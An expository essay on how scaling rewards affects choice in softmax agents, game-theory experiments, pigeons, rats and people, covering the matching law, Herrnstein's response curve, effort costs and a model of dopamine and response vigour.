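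The temperature is the amount of utility the agent gives up for each unit of information it processes. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the inverse temperature as setting an "exchange rate" between information and utility. At zero temperature, thinking uses up no utility, so the agent maximises exactly. If the temperature is too high for any thinking to be worthwhile, the agent sticks to its default.

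Suppose the agent chooses evenly by default between the options with values of 1 and 2, and the temperature is 1. It gives up 0.11 units of utility to thinking, which raises its chance of choosing the better option from 50% to 73%. Its expected utility is 1.73 before that deduction and 1.62 after it. If both values double, it gives up 0.33 units and the chance rises to 88%, which leaves an expected utility of 3.43 after the deduction. The agent does about three times as much thinking because a mistake now loses it twice as much utility, and it ends up slightly more than twice as well off.

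In economics, Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* derives a similar rule from a different starting point. Its decision-maker doesn't know the payoff of each option but can learn more about it with effort. Under the best strategy, choices follow a generalised softmax that depends on the decision-maker's prior beliefs as well as the true payoffs. Someone choosing between two insurance policies would read the small print more carefully if a bad choice could cost thousands of pounds than if it could cost ten.

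In both theories, the scale of utility matters because utility is weighed against the effort of thinking. If the stakes doubled and the same thinking took twice the effort, behaviour would not change. The rate of exchange between thinking and utility also depends on the agent. Ortega and Braun illustrate this with physical devices that each store one bit. Setting a coin to heads, closing a door and turning a train round all fix the same amount of information but take very different amounts of work.

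These theories show that softmax is the best rule for an agent whose thinking takes effort of a certain form, but not that every agent using softmax is saving effort. A programmer may add softmax just to make a program try different actions, and the program will respond to reward scale whether or not its thinking takes any effort.

### What mistakes reveal

If a decision rule responds to reward scale, an observer might be able to work out the scale from the agent's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows when this is possible by proving which changes to the rewards leave each kind of policy unchanged. The results assume that the agent's temperature stays fixed.

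| Change to the rewards | Optimal policies | Softmax policy | Maximum-entropy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Same |
| Moving reward between the possible results of an action, with the same expected reward | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant | Same | Generally different | Generally different |
| Any other change that keeps the same actions optimal | Same | Generally different | Generally different |

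Someone who watches an optimal agent learns which actions are best but not by how much, even with unlimited data. With a softmax agent, they can also work out the difference in value between two options, relative to the agent's temperature T, from how often it picks the worse one. If it picks the better option 73% of the time, the difference is T × ln(0.73/0.27), or about T. If it picks the better option 88% of the time, the difference is about 2T.

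The same applies when a person judges which of two behaviours is better, a common way of teaching a program what people want. If the person never makes a mistake, their answers reveal only the order of the returns, and multiplying the rewards doesn't change those answers. If their mistakes follow the softmax formula, they are more likely to get a pair wrong when the returns are close, so their error rates reveal the sizes of the differences. A noisy judge can therefore be more informative than a perfect one. According to the paper, this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. An ε-greedy judge, whose error rate is the same for every pair, would reveal only the order.

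An observer also needs to know the temperature, but usually can't measure it independently. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies this problem in games between two softmax players. Multiplying the rewards and the temperature by the same number leaves the players' behaviour unchanged, so an observer who sees only that behaviour can't distinguish a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake.

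Virk and colleagues get round this by assuming a fixed overall size for the rewards, which lets them calculate the temperature and the relative importance of different features of the game. In one simulation, they varied the assumed size from a tenth of the true size to ten times the true size. The estimates of relative importance stayed accurate, while the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the assumed size. The assumption is a choice of unit, much like setting tea at 1 and milk at 0. An observer can infer from softmax behaviour how large the rewards are relative to the temperature, but the absolute size of either is still a convention.

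### Multiplying the payoffs in a game

An experimenter can learn more than an observer by changing the rewards. If people choose by softmax and their temperature stays fixed, multiplying all the payoffs in a game should change how they play. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) tested this prediction in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*.

The prediction comes from quantal response equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player could gain by changing only their own. Multiplying the payoffs by a positive constant leaves it unchanged, because exact maximisers ignore scale. Quantal response equilibrium, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, replaces exact best responses with smoothed, random ones, and the players' beliefs about each other take this randomness into account. In the logit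 version, the smoothed response is softmax.

Suppose Ann chooses Up or Down while Bob chooses Left or Right. Ann earns 9 for Up and Left and 1 for Down and Right. Bob earns 1 for either of the other combinations, and all other payoffs are 0. In the Nash equilibrium, Ann plays Up 50% of the time and Bob plays Left 10% of the time. Under softmax with a temperature of 1, the predicted figures are 89% and 31%. Multiplying all the payoffs by four lowers these to 74% and 13%, much closer to the Nash equilibrium. Ann plays Up less often even though the payoff for Up and Left has grown from 9 to 36, because Bob now responds more sharply to her preference for Up.

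McKelvey and colleagues tested whether larger payoffs change behaviour in games with the same Nash equilibrium. The games were asymmetric, with two players, two options each and a single equilibrium in which both players randomise between their options. The data gave little support to the softmax prediction about payoff size, but the theory fitted significantly better when they extended it to allow for differences between people.

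Differences between people can hide much of the effect of scale. Suppose half of a group has a temperature of 0.25, the other half has a temperature of 4, and everyone chooses between two options whose values differ by 1. The low-temperature half takes the better option 98% of the time and the high-temperature half 56%, for an average of 77%. Doubling the payoffs would raise the average to only 81%, because the low-temperature half can hardly improve and the high-temperature half is still mostly guessing. A researcher who assumed that everyone had the same temperature would expect 92%. *Homogeneity Bias* similarly warns that when people differ, a single softmax parameter fitted to a whole group shouldn't be expected to stay the same from one game to another.

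The effect could also be weak because people judge each payoff relative to the others on offer, and finding that a model with varied temperatures fits better doesn't rule this out.

In later experiments, reported in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer found significant evidence that people's random choices respond to payoffs and that people differ. This supports the broad idea that people make a mistake less often when it would reduce their payoff more. It is weaker evidence about scale, because someone who chose options in proportion to their value would also respond to payoffs, but doubling every payoff would not change their choices. Nearly two decades after the first of these experiments, Pulford, Colman and Loomes (2018), in *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games*, still described the evidence on the size of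 incentives in games as limited.

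## What animals and people do when rewards grow

Larger rewards do not always make animals work harder. In *Concurrent performances*, Catania (1963) rewarded pigeons with grain for pecking either a single disc or two discs side by side. With one disc, lengthening each reward from three seconds to six did not change how fast the birds pecked. With two, the rate of pecking on each disc was directly proportional to the length of the reward it gave.

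Both results depend on how the apparatus gave out the grain. Catania used *variable-interval schedules*, in which a timer makes a reward available at irregular moments, perhaps once every two minutes on average, and the next peck collects it. Earlier pecks earn nothing, so a bird that pecks 60 times a minute collects hardly more grain than one that pecks 30 times. Under a *ratio schedule*, a reward comes after a certain number of pecks, so twice as many pecks earn twice as much grain.

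When there are two discs, each has its own timer, and both run all the time. A reward that becomes available on the left waits there while the bird pecks on the right, so it makes sense for the bird to visit both discs even if one gives much more grain. The experimenter wants to know how the bird divides its pecks.

### The matching law

Two years earlier, Herrnstein had found the same kind of proportionality for the frequency of rewards. Herrnstein (2008), in *Sobre a lei do efeito*, a Portuguese translation of an article from 1970, describes the experiment. Two timers together provided up to 40 rewards an hour, and Herrnstein varied how many of the 40 came from each disc. The birds' pecks followed the rewards closely. A bird that got three quarters of its grain from the left disc gave that disc about three quarters of its pecks. If B is the number of pecks per minute on a disc and r is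 the number of rewards per hour that it yields, the matching law says

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

Herrnstein's pigeons pecked about 100 times for each reward, so they could have divided their pecks very differently from their rewards. When the two discs gave equal amounts of grain, a bird could have given the left disc anything from 0.5% to 99.5% of its pecks, but it gave it about half. If every peck had earned a reward, the result would have been trivial, because each disc's share of pecks would have equalled its share of rewards whatever the bird did.

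The result needed one adjustment to the apparatus, which was that pecks earned nothing for 1.5 seconds after a bird switched discs. Without this delay, the birds divided their pecks roughly evenly, however the discs differed. Herrnstein suspected that they were learning to alternate, because a peck on the left followed by a rewarded peck on the right can become a single habit.

Other researchers found matching with three discs, in rats that pressed a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain, and in pigeons whose only response was to stand on one side of the cage. On ratio schedules, animals can match only by choosing one option exclusively. If one disc gives a reward for every 50 pecks on average and the other for every 200, a disc's share of the pecks can equal its share of the rewards only if the bird ignores one disc altogether. Animals in such experiments usually settle on one option,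 most often the better one, which a planner would also choose.

Later experiments showed that animals often fall somewhat short of exact matching, so psychologists now use a generalised version:

B₁/B₂ = b · (r₁/r₂)ˢ

The constant b represents any bias, such as a liking for the left side of the cage. The exponent s is the animal's *sensitivity* to the ratio of rewards. The equation reduces to Herrnstein's law when both equal 1. For animals on two interval schedules, s is typically about 0.8. With no bias, a disc that gives twice as many rewards as the other then gets 1.74 times as many pecks, or 64% of the total instead of the 67% expected under Herrnstein's law.

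Like strict matching, the generalised law depends only on the ratio of rewards, so it predicts that an animal's choices stay the same when all rewards grow by the same factor. This assumes that s does not change as rewards grow, which only an experiment can establish.

### How much behaviour in total

The matching law describes how an animal divides its pecks, but not how many it makes. The simplest law for the number, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed in 1938, is B = k · r, where B is the response rate, r is the reward rate and k is a fixed number of responses per reward. Under this law, an animal rewarded every five minutes should respond twice as fast as one rewarded every ten. This is an exact form of the popular claim about animals, but Skinner's own data did not support it.

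Herrnstein's data seemed to revive the idea that responding rises in proportion to reward, because pecking on each disc did rise in proportion to the rewards from that disc. But the two discs together always gave 40 rewards an hour, so an equation in which pecking depends on a disc's *share* of the rewards fits the data equally well. The two equations give different predictions when the total changes, and the evidence favours the one based on shares. If an experimenter adds rewards on one disc, pecking on the other declines, even though its own rewards haven't changed.

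Taken literally, the equation with shares has an absurd consequence for a cage with only one disc. That disc always provides 100% of the grain, so the rate of pecking should never vary. Herrnstein's solution was to count the other things a pigeon can do. Even in a bare cage it can scratch, preen or look around, and these activities have rewards of their own. If rₑ stands for all such rewards, measured in the same units as the grain, then

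B = k · r / (r + rₑ)

where k is now the rate at which the bird would peck if it did nothing else. Suppose k is 100 pecks a minute and rₑ is 20 rewards an hour. Raising r from 20 to 40 increases the rate of pecking from 50 to 67. The next doubling, to 80, brings it to 80, and a doubling from 200 to 400 only takes it from 91 to 95. If preening and the rest also became twice as rewarding when r went from 20 to 40, the rate would stay at 50. The curve therefore depends on relative rewards too. Experimenters see pecking increase because they add grain and leave the other rewards alone.

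Herrnstein checked the curve against the records of six pigeons that had worked for between 10 and about 300 rewards an hour. Almost all the points lay on or close to the curve, although k and rₑ differed from bird to bird.

For pigeons in a standard cage, rₑ is typically between 1 and 10 rewards an hour, which may explain why Catania's birds seemed indifferent when they had only one disc. Suppose a bird gets 30 rewards an hour, rₑ is 7, and a six-second reward counts as two three-second ones. Doubling the grain then raises the rate of pecking from 81% of its maximum to 90%, an increase of about a tenth that day-to-day variation could easily hide.

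Herrnstein thought this was a general problem with experiments on a single response. Researchers isolate a hungry animal and give it little else to do, so food makes up nearly all the reward available. This makes the behaviour stable but puts the animal on the flat part of the curve. He observed that in three decades researchers had found few interesting relations between reward and the rate of responding.

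For two discs, the equation becomes

B₁ = k · r₁ / (r₁ + r₂ + rₑ)

*Comparing Common Procedures Used to Manipulate Reinforcer Magnitude*, a doctoral dissertation by Yencha (2021), reports that Catania's rewards lasted 3, 4.5 or 6 seconds. These can be paired to total nine seconds across the two discs, as 3 and 6 or as 4.5 and 4.5. The equation's denominator is then constant, so pecking on each disc is directly proportional to the reward there. The same equation can therefore account for a nearly flat response with one disc and a proportional response with two.

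### More food on both discs

One direct way to test reward scale is to increase the rewards on both discs while keeping their ratio the same. McSweeney (1977), in *Sum of responding as a function of sum of reinforcement*, did this with four hungry pigeons. One disc always offered rewards four times as often as the other, and each reward was three seconds of access to grain. Together the discs offered from 25 to 300 rewards an hour, depending on the schedule. The birds worked on each schedule daily until their behaviour settled, which usually took two to four weeks.

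The table gives averages for the four birds. The middle column shows what Herrnstein's curve predicts with McSweeney's estimates of 45.5 pecks a minute for k and 7.3 rewards an hour for rₑ.

| Rewards collected per hour | Pecks per minute on both discs | Prediction of the curve | Richer disc's share of rewards | Richer disc's share of pecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 33.1 | 34.1 | 80% | 81% |
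| 34 | 39.5 | 37.4 | 82% | 79% |
| 42 | 38.7 | 38.8 | 83% | 82% |
| 65 | 43.5 | 40.9 | 83% | 83% |
| 135 | 42.2 | 43.2 | 83% | 78% |
| 266 | 44.4 | 44.3 | 88% | 86% |

The birds pecked only a third more with twelve times as much food. The increase ranged from 23% for the least responsive bird to 48% for the most responsive. The way they divided their pecks between the discs hardly changed over most of the range. It shifted in the last row, following the division of rewards they actually got, which had changed because the birds collected only about half of the rewards available from the poorer disc.

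A different equation leads to much the same conclusion. Catania reported in another 1963 article, also called *Concurrent performances*, that the total rate of pecking on two discs was proportional to the total reward rate raised to the power of one sixth. Doubling the reward rate would then increase pecking by 12%. For McSweeney's birds, the power that best fitted their average was only 0.09, so each doubling would increase pecking by about 6%. Herrnstein's curve fitted three of the four birds better than a power law did, though it has two adjustable constants and Catania's equation has one.

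More food can even reduce pecking. McSweeney cites an earlier experiment in which birds received between 9 and 900 rewards an hour in total. They pecked more as the total rose to an intermediate level, but less at 900, possibly because they were filling up.

Catania's article also shows that the rewards from one disc, not the pecking they produce, reduce pecking on the other. In one condition, a signal appeared whenever a reward was ready on one disc. The birds almost stopped pecking that disc at other times but still collected its grain. If pecking one disc reduced pecking on the other, the birds should then have pecked the other disc more. Instead, they pecked it at the rate that the equation predicts from the rewards alone.

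### Does a larger scale sharpen preferences?

McSweeney's experiment used only one ratio of rewards, so it can't show whether s is constant. Alsop and Elliffe (1988) tested this more directly, also with pigeons and two discs. Behaviorist Book Club's *Concurrent-schedule performance*, a summary for behaviour therapists, reports that the birds became less sensitive to the ratio of rewards when rewards were scarce overall, so a disc four times as rewarding as the other attracted a smaller majority of pecks than it did when rewards were plentiful.

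This is a failure of scale-invariance in the direction that softmax choice predicts, since shrinking all the values makes a softmax agent choose more evenly. But a small extra reward that the experimenter doesn't control could also explain it. Suppose pecking either disc brings an extra reward worth 2 rewards an hour. Discs with 40 and 10 rewards an hour are then worth 42 and 12, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. If the experimenter cuts the rewards to 4 and 1, the discs are worth 6 and 3, a ratio of only 2 to 1. An animal that matched perfectly would show a weaker preference in the second case because the experimenter had scaled only part of the reward.

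Those experiments changed how often rewards came, and McLean and Blampied also changed their size. They had twelve pigeons choose between two discs and varied how often each disc gave a reward. Both discs gave rewards of the same size, which was small in some conditions and large in others. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club, the birds were equally sensitive to the ratio of reward frequencies in both cases. A softmax agent with a fixed temperature should have shown stronger preferences when the rewards were large.

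Other data, including those of Logue and Chavarro (1987), challenge the assumption that only relative rewards matter. The matching law's claim that scale is irrelevant therefore looks like a good approximation rather than an exact law. It held when McSweeney increased rewards twelvefold and when McLean and Blampied changed reward size, but it can fail, particularly when rewards are rare.

### Larger rewards compared with more frequent ones

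Making rewards more frequent or making them larger can double the grain an animal gets in an hour, but animals respond somewhat differently to the two changes. In *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, Costa, da Silva and colleagues (2025) conclude from their own results and earlier research that the frequency of rewards generally affects behaviour more than their size does. In one of the experiments they cite, Todorov varied both for pigeons choosing between two discs and found that frequency had the stronger effect on choice.

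In the generalised matching law, this would mean that s is lower for size than for frequency. If s were 0.5 for size, a disc that gave twice as much grain per reward as the other would get 1.41 times as many pecks, or 59% of the total.

The gap between the effects of reward size and reward frequency may come partly from how researchers run these experiments. Keller and Gollub (1977) put pigeons through eight schedules in succession, varying both the length and the frequency of rewards. Each had less effect than it does when varied alone. They then gave each of seven new pigeons just one schedule. According to their abstract on Behaviorist Book Club, each of these birds divided its pecks between the discs in close proportion to the total time with food that each disc provided. Experience with earlier schedules may therefore make an animal less sensitive to the current one.

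Doubling a pigeon's time at the grain doesn't always double how much it eats. Yencha describes measurements by Robert Epstein, who found that with one older type of feeder, pigeons ate in proportion to the time available only up to about seven seconds, and ate no more when given longer. Catania's rewards were below this limit, but some other experimenters used ten-second rewards, and many didn't report which feeder they had.

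Hall and Lattal avoided part of this problem by combining the frequency of rewards with the time the birds spent eating. For three of their four pigeons, the rate of pecking on a single disc followed a curve like Herrnstein's. This gives some support to the idea that a large reward works like several small ones.

### When a larger reward changes the rate of responding

A 1967 experiment by Neuringer measured both choice and pecking speed within a single trial. A pigeon's first peck selected one of two discs and switched off the other. The bird then pecked the chosen disc, and the first peck after five seconds ended the trial, sometimes with grain and sometimes with a brief blackout. Grain from the right disc always lasted two seconds, while the left disc offered durations of up to ten. All three pigeons chose the left disc more often, but once they had chosen, their pecking rate did not vary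 systematically with reward size.

Yencha repeated the comparison with three pigeons and found the same pattern. Reward length affected behaviour most clearly when the bird's choice determined the length and when both lengths were available in the same session. When the experimenter changed the length regardless of what the bird did, the change had no effect.

Other experiments with one response at a time have given mixed results. Costa and colleagues mention one in which, in three quarters of the comparisons, pigeons pecked faster for six seconds of grain than for two. In another, only one of two pigeons pecked faster for 7.5 seconds than for 2.5. Yencha describes an experiment by Reed in which four rats received either one food pellet or four at a time. On an interval schedule, three of the rats pressed their lever less often for the larger reward, and the fourth showed no consistent change.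 On a ratio schedule, two pressed more often, one pressed less often, and one showed no consistent change.

There is a possible explanation for these reversals. Reed and Wright gave rats a task in two stages. The first stage required them to wait between presses, and the second was a ratio schedule, which rewards rapid pressing. With larger rewards, the rats slowed down in the first stage and sped up in the second. A larger reward, on this account, brings behaviour closer to whatever the schedule favours, which can mean doing less. (A later experiment on the waiting task found a different effect, so this isn't settled.)

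Whether extra effort can earn extra reward also matters. Gentry and Eskew gave pigeons eight-second trials that each ended with grain. On some days, every peck added a quarter of a second of access to the grain. On other days, the birds got 2.5 seconds however much they pecked, and they pecked more slowly. An interval schedule is much closer to the second arrangement, because pecking faster brings the next reward hardly any sooner, even when each reward is six seconds of grain instead of three.

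A *progressive-ratio schedule* removes this difficulty by making each reward require more work than the last. The first might take 5 lever presses, the next 10, then 15, and so on until the animal gives up. The number of presses required when it stops is its *breakpoint*. Yencha reports that larger rewards tend to produce higher breakpoints. Reward size therefore affects how hard an animal will work, even where it has no visible effect on how fast an animal pecks for grain when a timer controls the grain's availability.

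Effort is more plausibly proportional to reward size here than in Catania's single-disc experiment. An animal willing to make at most 20 presses per gram of food would stop at 20 presses for a one-gram reward and 40 for a two-gram reward. But the tendency Yencha reports is only that larger rewards raise the breakpoint, and a rise from 20 to 25 presses would fit it equally well.

### Higher pay for people

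Costa and colleagues ran a human version of the single-disc experiment. Three students clicked a button on a screen that changed colour every few minutes. A timer made a reward available every 30 seconds on average. Each reward was 0.05 Brazilian reais under one colour and 0.50 under the other. Over a full session, the students earned about 12 reais under the better-paid colour and about 1.20 under the other, but they clicked at similar rates under both.

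The researchers suspected that the students were ignoring money they would receive only at the end. In a second experiment, an experimenter handed two new participants a coin for each reward, and the coins for one colour were worth twenty times as much as those for the other. Two others got one snack or three, depending on the colour, and had to eat them on the spot. The sessions took place at lunchtime, when the participants had not eaten for at least three hours. They again responded at similar rates under both colours.

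Larger rewards also failed to make people more persistent. The researchers replaced the mouse with a stiff spring-loaded button that took about 70 times as much force to press. Most participants slowed down, but with few exceptions they slowed about as much for the larger rewards as for the smaller ones. When the same four people got equal-sized rewards every 10 seconds under one colour and every 100 seconds under the other, the stiff button generally slowed them less under the colour with more frequent rewards. This makes it unlikely that the button was simply a poor test of persistence.

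Even so, this is weak evidence that people are indifferent to pay. There were only seven participants, the sums were small (half a real was worth about 15 US cents), and the students could get money and food elsewhere, unlike a hungry pigeon in a laboratory. Clicking faster also earned them almost nothing extra, so they may have cared about the money but had little reason to speed up, like a worker on a fixed salary who gets a raise.

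Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002) asked people to choose between a safer gamble, with prizes of $2.00 and $1.60, and a riskier one, with prizes of $3.85 and $0.10. They varied the chance of winning the higher prize in each gamble. When they multiplied all the prizes by 20 or more and paid out real money, people chose the safer gamble more often. Multiplying imaginary prizes had no such effect.

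Holt and Laury multiplied sums of money, not utilities, so their result doesn't violate the theorem about utility functions. An expected-utility maximiser can also become more cautious as the stakes rise, as these people did, but its utility function must level off more sharply at large sums than a square root does. If the utility of a prize were the square root of its value in dollars, each extra dollar would add less utility than the one before, but multiplying every prize by 20 would multiply every utility by about 4.5, and no choice would change.

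### Which kind of proportionality

These experiments do not support Skinner's version of the claim, that twice the reward produces twice the behaviour. Herrnstein's version, in which the *share* of behaviour that goes to an option follows its share of the reward, fits the data on interval schedules. The two versions predict different behaviour even when an experimenter doubles only one reward.

Suppose two discs each give three seconds of grain, and the bird's other rewards are small enough to ignore. Doubling the left disc's reward to six seconds raises its share of the grain from one half to two thirds, so the bird should peck it only a third more often. Pecking on the left would double only if the right disc's reward fell as the left's rose. For example, if the left went from three seconds to six while the right went from six to three, the left disc's share would rise from one third to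 two thirds.

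## What exactly is doubled: costs, competing rewards and time

The proof about AIXI doubles every number that the agent adds up. An experimenter who gives a pigeon six seconds of grain instead of three leaves most of those numbers alone. Pecking is as tiring as before, and preening and resting are as pleasant. The popular contrast between planners and animals therefore often compares different operations. "Doubling the reward" can mean at least four things:

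- *Doubling the whole utility function*: everything that matters to the agent counts twice as much, including effort, danger and rest.
- *Doubling one source of reward*: food counts twice as much, and everything else counts as before.
- *Doubling rewards for one period only*: food counts twice as much for an hour, or for a single choice, and then returns to normal.
- *Doubling a physical amount*: the agent gets twice as many grams of food, which may have less than twice the utility.

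The invariance theorem covers only the first operation. The other three change some utilities relative to others, so even an agent that always takes the best option may behave differently.

### Food against effort

Suppose an agent presses a lever p times a minute. The food it earns is worth m · ln(p), where m sets how much food matters to the agent, and each press takes effort worth c. The agent's utility is

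U(p) = m · ln(p) − c · p

The logarithm means that each extra press earns less than the one before. (The formula only makes sense above one press a minute, because the logarithm is negative below that.) Pressing slightly faster brings in food worth m/p per extra press and takes effort worth c. The agent gains by speeding up as long as m/p is larger than c, so its best rate is the one at which they are equal:

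p = m/c

| Change | m | c | Best rate (presses per minute) | Utility at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 3.99 |
| Food counts double | 4 | 0.1 | 40 | 10.76 |
| Effort counts half | 2 | 0.05 | 40 | 5.38 |
| Food and effort both count double | 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 7.98 |

This agent maximises its utility exactly, with no softmax and no learning, and it presses twice as fast when only the value of food is doubled. If the weight on effort is doubled too, its whole utility doubles and its behaviour stays the same, as the theorem requires. An animal that responds in proportion to its food could therefore be a perfect utility maximiser.

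Exact proportionality depends on the logarithm. If the food were worth m · √p instead, doubling m would quadruple the best rate. If every press earned the same amount of food for the same effort, the agent would either press as fast as it could or not press at all, so doubling the food would usually change nothing. An interval schedule gives a result in between. Suppose a timer makes a reward available after a minute on average, and each reward is worth 100 times the effort of a press. The best rate is then 9 presses a minute, and doubling the reward's worth raises it to about 13.

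The rate of pressing reveals only the ratio of m to c, as the second and third rows of the table show. *Putting desire on a budget* makes a similar point about breakpoints, the amount of work at which an animal gives up. A breakpoint reflects the benefit of a reward weighed against the effort of getting it, though researchers have traditionally treated it as a measure of the reward's value. Raising dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, raises breakpoints. Some researchers think this is because dopamine makes rewards more attractive, which would raise m, while others think it makes animals less sensitive to effort, which would lower c.

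Doubling the food's value for one period can also shift effort into that period from other times. Suppose the agent has a fixed number of presses to divide between morning and afternoon, and its gain in each half of the day has the logarithmic form. It does best by dividing the presses in proportion to m. If food counts double only in the morning, the morning's share of the presses rises from one half to two thirds. If food counts double all day, the presses stay evenly divided.

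The same calculation, applied to two levers available at once, reproduces Herrnstein's matching law. Matching is therefore compatible with exact maximisation, at least when returns diminish in this way. But this doesn't show that pigeons maximise anything, because other rules also produce matching.

### Twice the food, less than twice the utility

An experimenter can change m only by changing the amount of food. If the utility of a meal is the square root of its weight, doubling the weight multiplies m by 1.41, and the agent in the example goes from 20 presses a minute to 28. Doubling its pressing would take four times as much food.

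*Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards reveals the cost-structure* (Steverson, Chung and colleagues, 2019) models the utility of x dollars as xᵃ. It cites earlier research that puts the exponent a between 0.4 and 1 for the large majority of people. Doubling a sum would then multiply its utility by between 1.32 and 2. We can infer little from an exponent for money about the utility of grain to a pigeon, which depends on how much the bird has already eaten.

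An experimenter can avoid the effect of diminishing utility by doubling the probability of a reward instead of its size. If a pellet arrives with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, its contribution to expected utility doubles, whatever the shape of the utility function. Diminishing utility might therefore explain part of the finding that reward frequency affects pigeons' choices more than reward size does. But frequent rewards also make the bird less hungry over a session, so this method works reliably only while its hunger stays about the same.

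### Competing drives in one body

Food competes with other things an animal needs, such as safety. Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, treats a mind as a collection of selfish parts that compete in this way. In W-learning, learning programs bid for control of a shared body, and the program with the highest W-value chooses the action.

An ordinary reinforcement learning program uses the values it has learned only to find the best action, and their sizes have no further use. Humphrys argues in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that the sizes become useful when several programs share a body. They show how much a program loses if the body takes an action other than that program's best one, and therefore where the program can compromise with little loss.

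Suppose a robot animal has one program for food and another for safety. The food program's estimated return is 10 for visiting a feeder and 4 for hiding. The safety program's estimated return is 0 for visiting the feeder and 8 for hiding. If each program's W-value is the return it would lose if the other program chose the action, the contest goes as follows.

| Change | Food program's W-value | Safety program's W-value | What the animal does |
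|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 4 = 6 | 8 − 0 = 8 | Hides |
| Food program's rewards doubled | 20 − 8 = 12 | 8 | Visits the feeder |
| Both programs' rewards doubled | 12 | 16 − 0 = 16 | Hides |
| Ten added to both of the food program's returns | 20 − 14 = 6 | 8 | Hides |

The food program proposes visiting the feeder in every row, but it controls the body only when its rewards double and the safety program's do not. A single planner that added the two programs' returns would behave the same way here, because hiding is worth 12 and visiting the feeder 10 at first, but 16 and 20 after the food rewards double. In both designs, the animal's behaviour changes because one source of reward has grown relative to the other.

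Raising only some of a program's rewards can weaken it. In the earlier example with a best event and a good event, action A had a return of 3 and action B a return of 4. A program with these returns loses 1 if another program controls the body and chooses A. Doubling all its rewards raises that loss to 2. Doubling only the reward for the best event raises A's return to 6 and leaves B's at 4, so A becomes the program's best action. The program then loses nothing when the other program chooses A, and its W-value falls to zero. Humphrys warns that a change like this can alter the rest of the competition, because the program's best action may now match that of some rivals and differ from that of others.

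Humphrys designed W-learning for artificial creatures, which leaves open whether brains settle conflicts in this way. In an experiment, a larger food reward can make a hungry animal leave its shelter even if its preferences among foods and its fear of predators have not changed.

### How fast to act

Models of learning often let an agent choose what to do but not how quickly to do it. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, model a rat that chooses both. At each step, the rat picks an action, such as pressing a lever, poking its nose into the food tray or grooming, and a latency τ, the time the action will take.

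Acting quickly takes more effort. The model includes a cost of Cᵥ/τ, where Cᵥ is a constant, so doing something in half the time doubles this cost. Acting slowly is costly too, because the rat could be earning rewards in the meantime. If R is the rat's average reward per second after subtracting the costs of its actions, an action that takes τ seconds uses up time worth R · τ. Economists call this an *opportunity cost*. On a ratio schedule, where waiting doesn't affect the next reward, the best latency minimises the sum

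Cᵥ/τ + R · τ

Lengthening τ slightly reduces the first term at a rate of Cᵥ/τ² and increases the second at a rate of R. The sum is smallest when these rates are equal, which gives

τ = √(Cᵥ/R)

If Cᵥ is 4 and R is 1, the best latency is 2 seconds, with a total cost of 4. Taking either 1 second or 4 seconds would bring the total to 5. If R rises to 4, the best latency falls to 1 second. Niv and colleagues describe latency as inversely proportional to the average reward rate, but their equation contains a square root. Doubling R therefore shortens the latency by only 29%, and R has to quadruple before the rat acts twice as fast. If Cᵥ doubles along with R, the best latency stays the same. (The simulated rats would still change somewhat, because they choose by softmax, which makes them more consistent when all the values grow.)

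Doubling the utility of the food is different from doubling R. Suppose every press earns a pellet with a utility of 4, and eating takes no time. With Cᵥ at 4, the best latency is 2 seconds and R is 1. If the pellet's utility doubles to 8, the best latency falls to 1 second and R rises to 4. The rat's rate of pressing is therefore exactly proportional to the utility of its food.

Time spent eating weakens this response. If a pellet takes five seconds to eat and has a utility of 9, the best latency is again 2 seconds and R is again 1. Doubling the pellet's utility raises R only to about 2.4 and shortens the latency to 1.3 seconds, which makes each press about 54% faster.

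The average reward rate, R, affects every action, including those that don't lead to food. Hunger makes food more valuable, which raises R, so a second spent grooming or drinking means giving up more reward. This may explain why hungry rats are generally "jumpy" and even press a lever for water more vigorously. To illustrate this, Niv and colleagues assume that hunger triples a pellet's utility, but the figure is arbitrary because the available data don't settle it.

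### Testing the model of vigour

Niv and colleagues propose that the background level of dopamine, probably in a brain region called the nucleus accumbens, signals the average reward rate. Drugs that raise dopamine make animals more active before they could have learned anything new. Destroying dopamine connections in this region makes rats press a lever less for food, especially when each pellet requires many presses.

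The model reproduces this pattern when R falls by 60%. In the simulation, each press slows down on every schedule, but on easy schedules the rats spend most of the session eating, so the total number of presses hardly changes. Niv and colleagues therefore recommend timing individual presses instead of counting presses per session. Their model also implies that more valuable rewards should speed up responding, but the experiments on pigeons with a single disc found this only some of the time.

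Dopamine loss can also change which option a rat chooses. In one experiment, rats could climb a barrier to get four pellets or walk freely to a single pellet. Healthy rats usually climbed, but rats with less dopamine preferred the single pellet. Niv and colleagues suggest that dopamine loss weakens what the rats learn from both rewards, perhaps by half, while the climb takes as much effort as before. Suppose a rat needs a gain of more than two pellets to justify that effort. The three extra pellets are normally enough, but halving both rewards reduces the gain to the equivalent of 1.5 pellets, so the rat chooses the single pellet.

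According to *Safety out of control*, direct tests have since confirmed that dopamine affects vigour in tasks with rewards. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), which tested healthy people on two tasks involving effort, challenges the theory's claim that dopamine does this by signalling the value of time. The square-root formula could still be right, since it follows from the assumed costs and not from any claim about dopamine.

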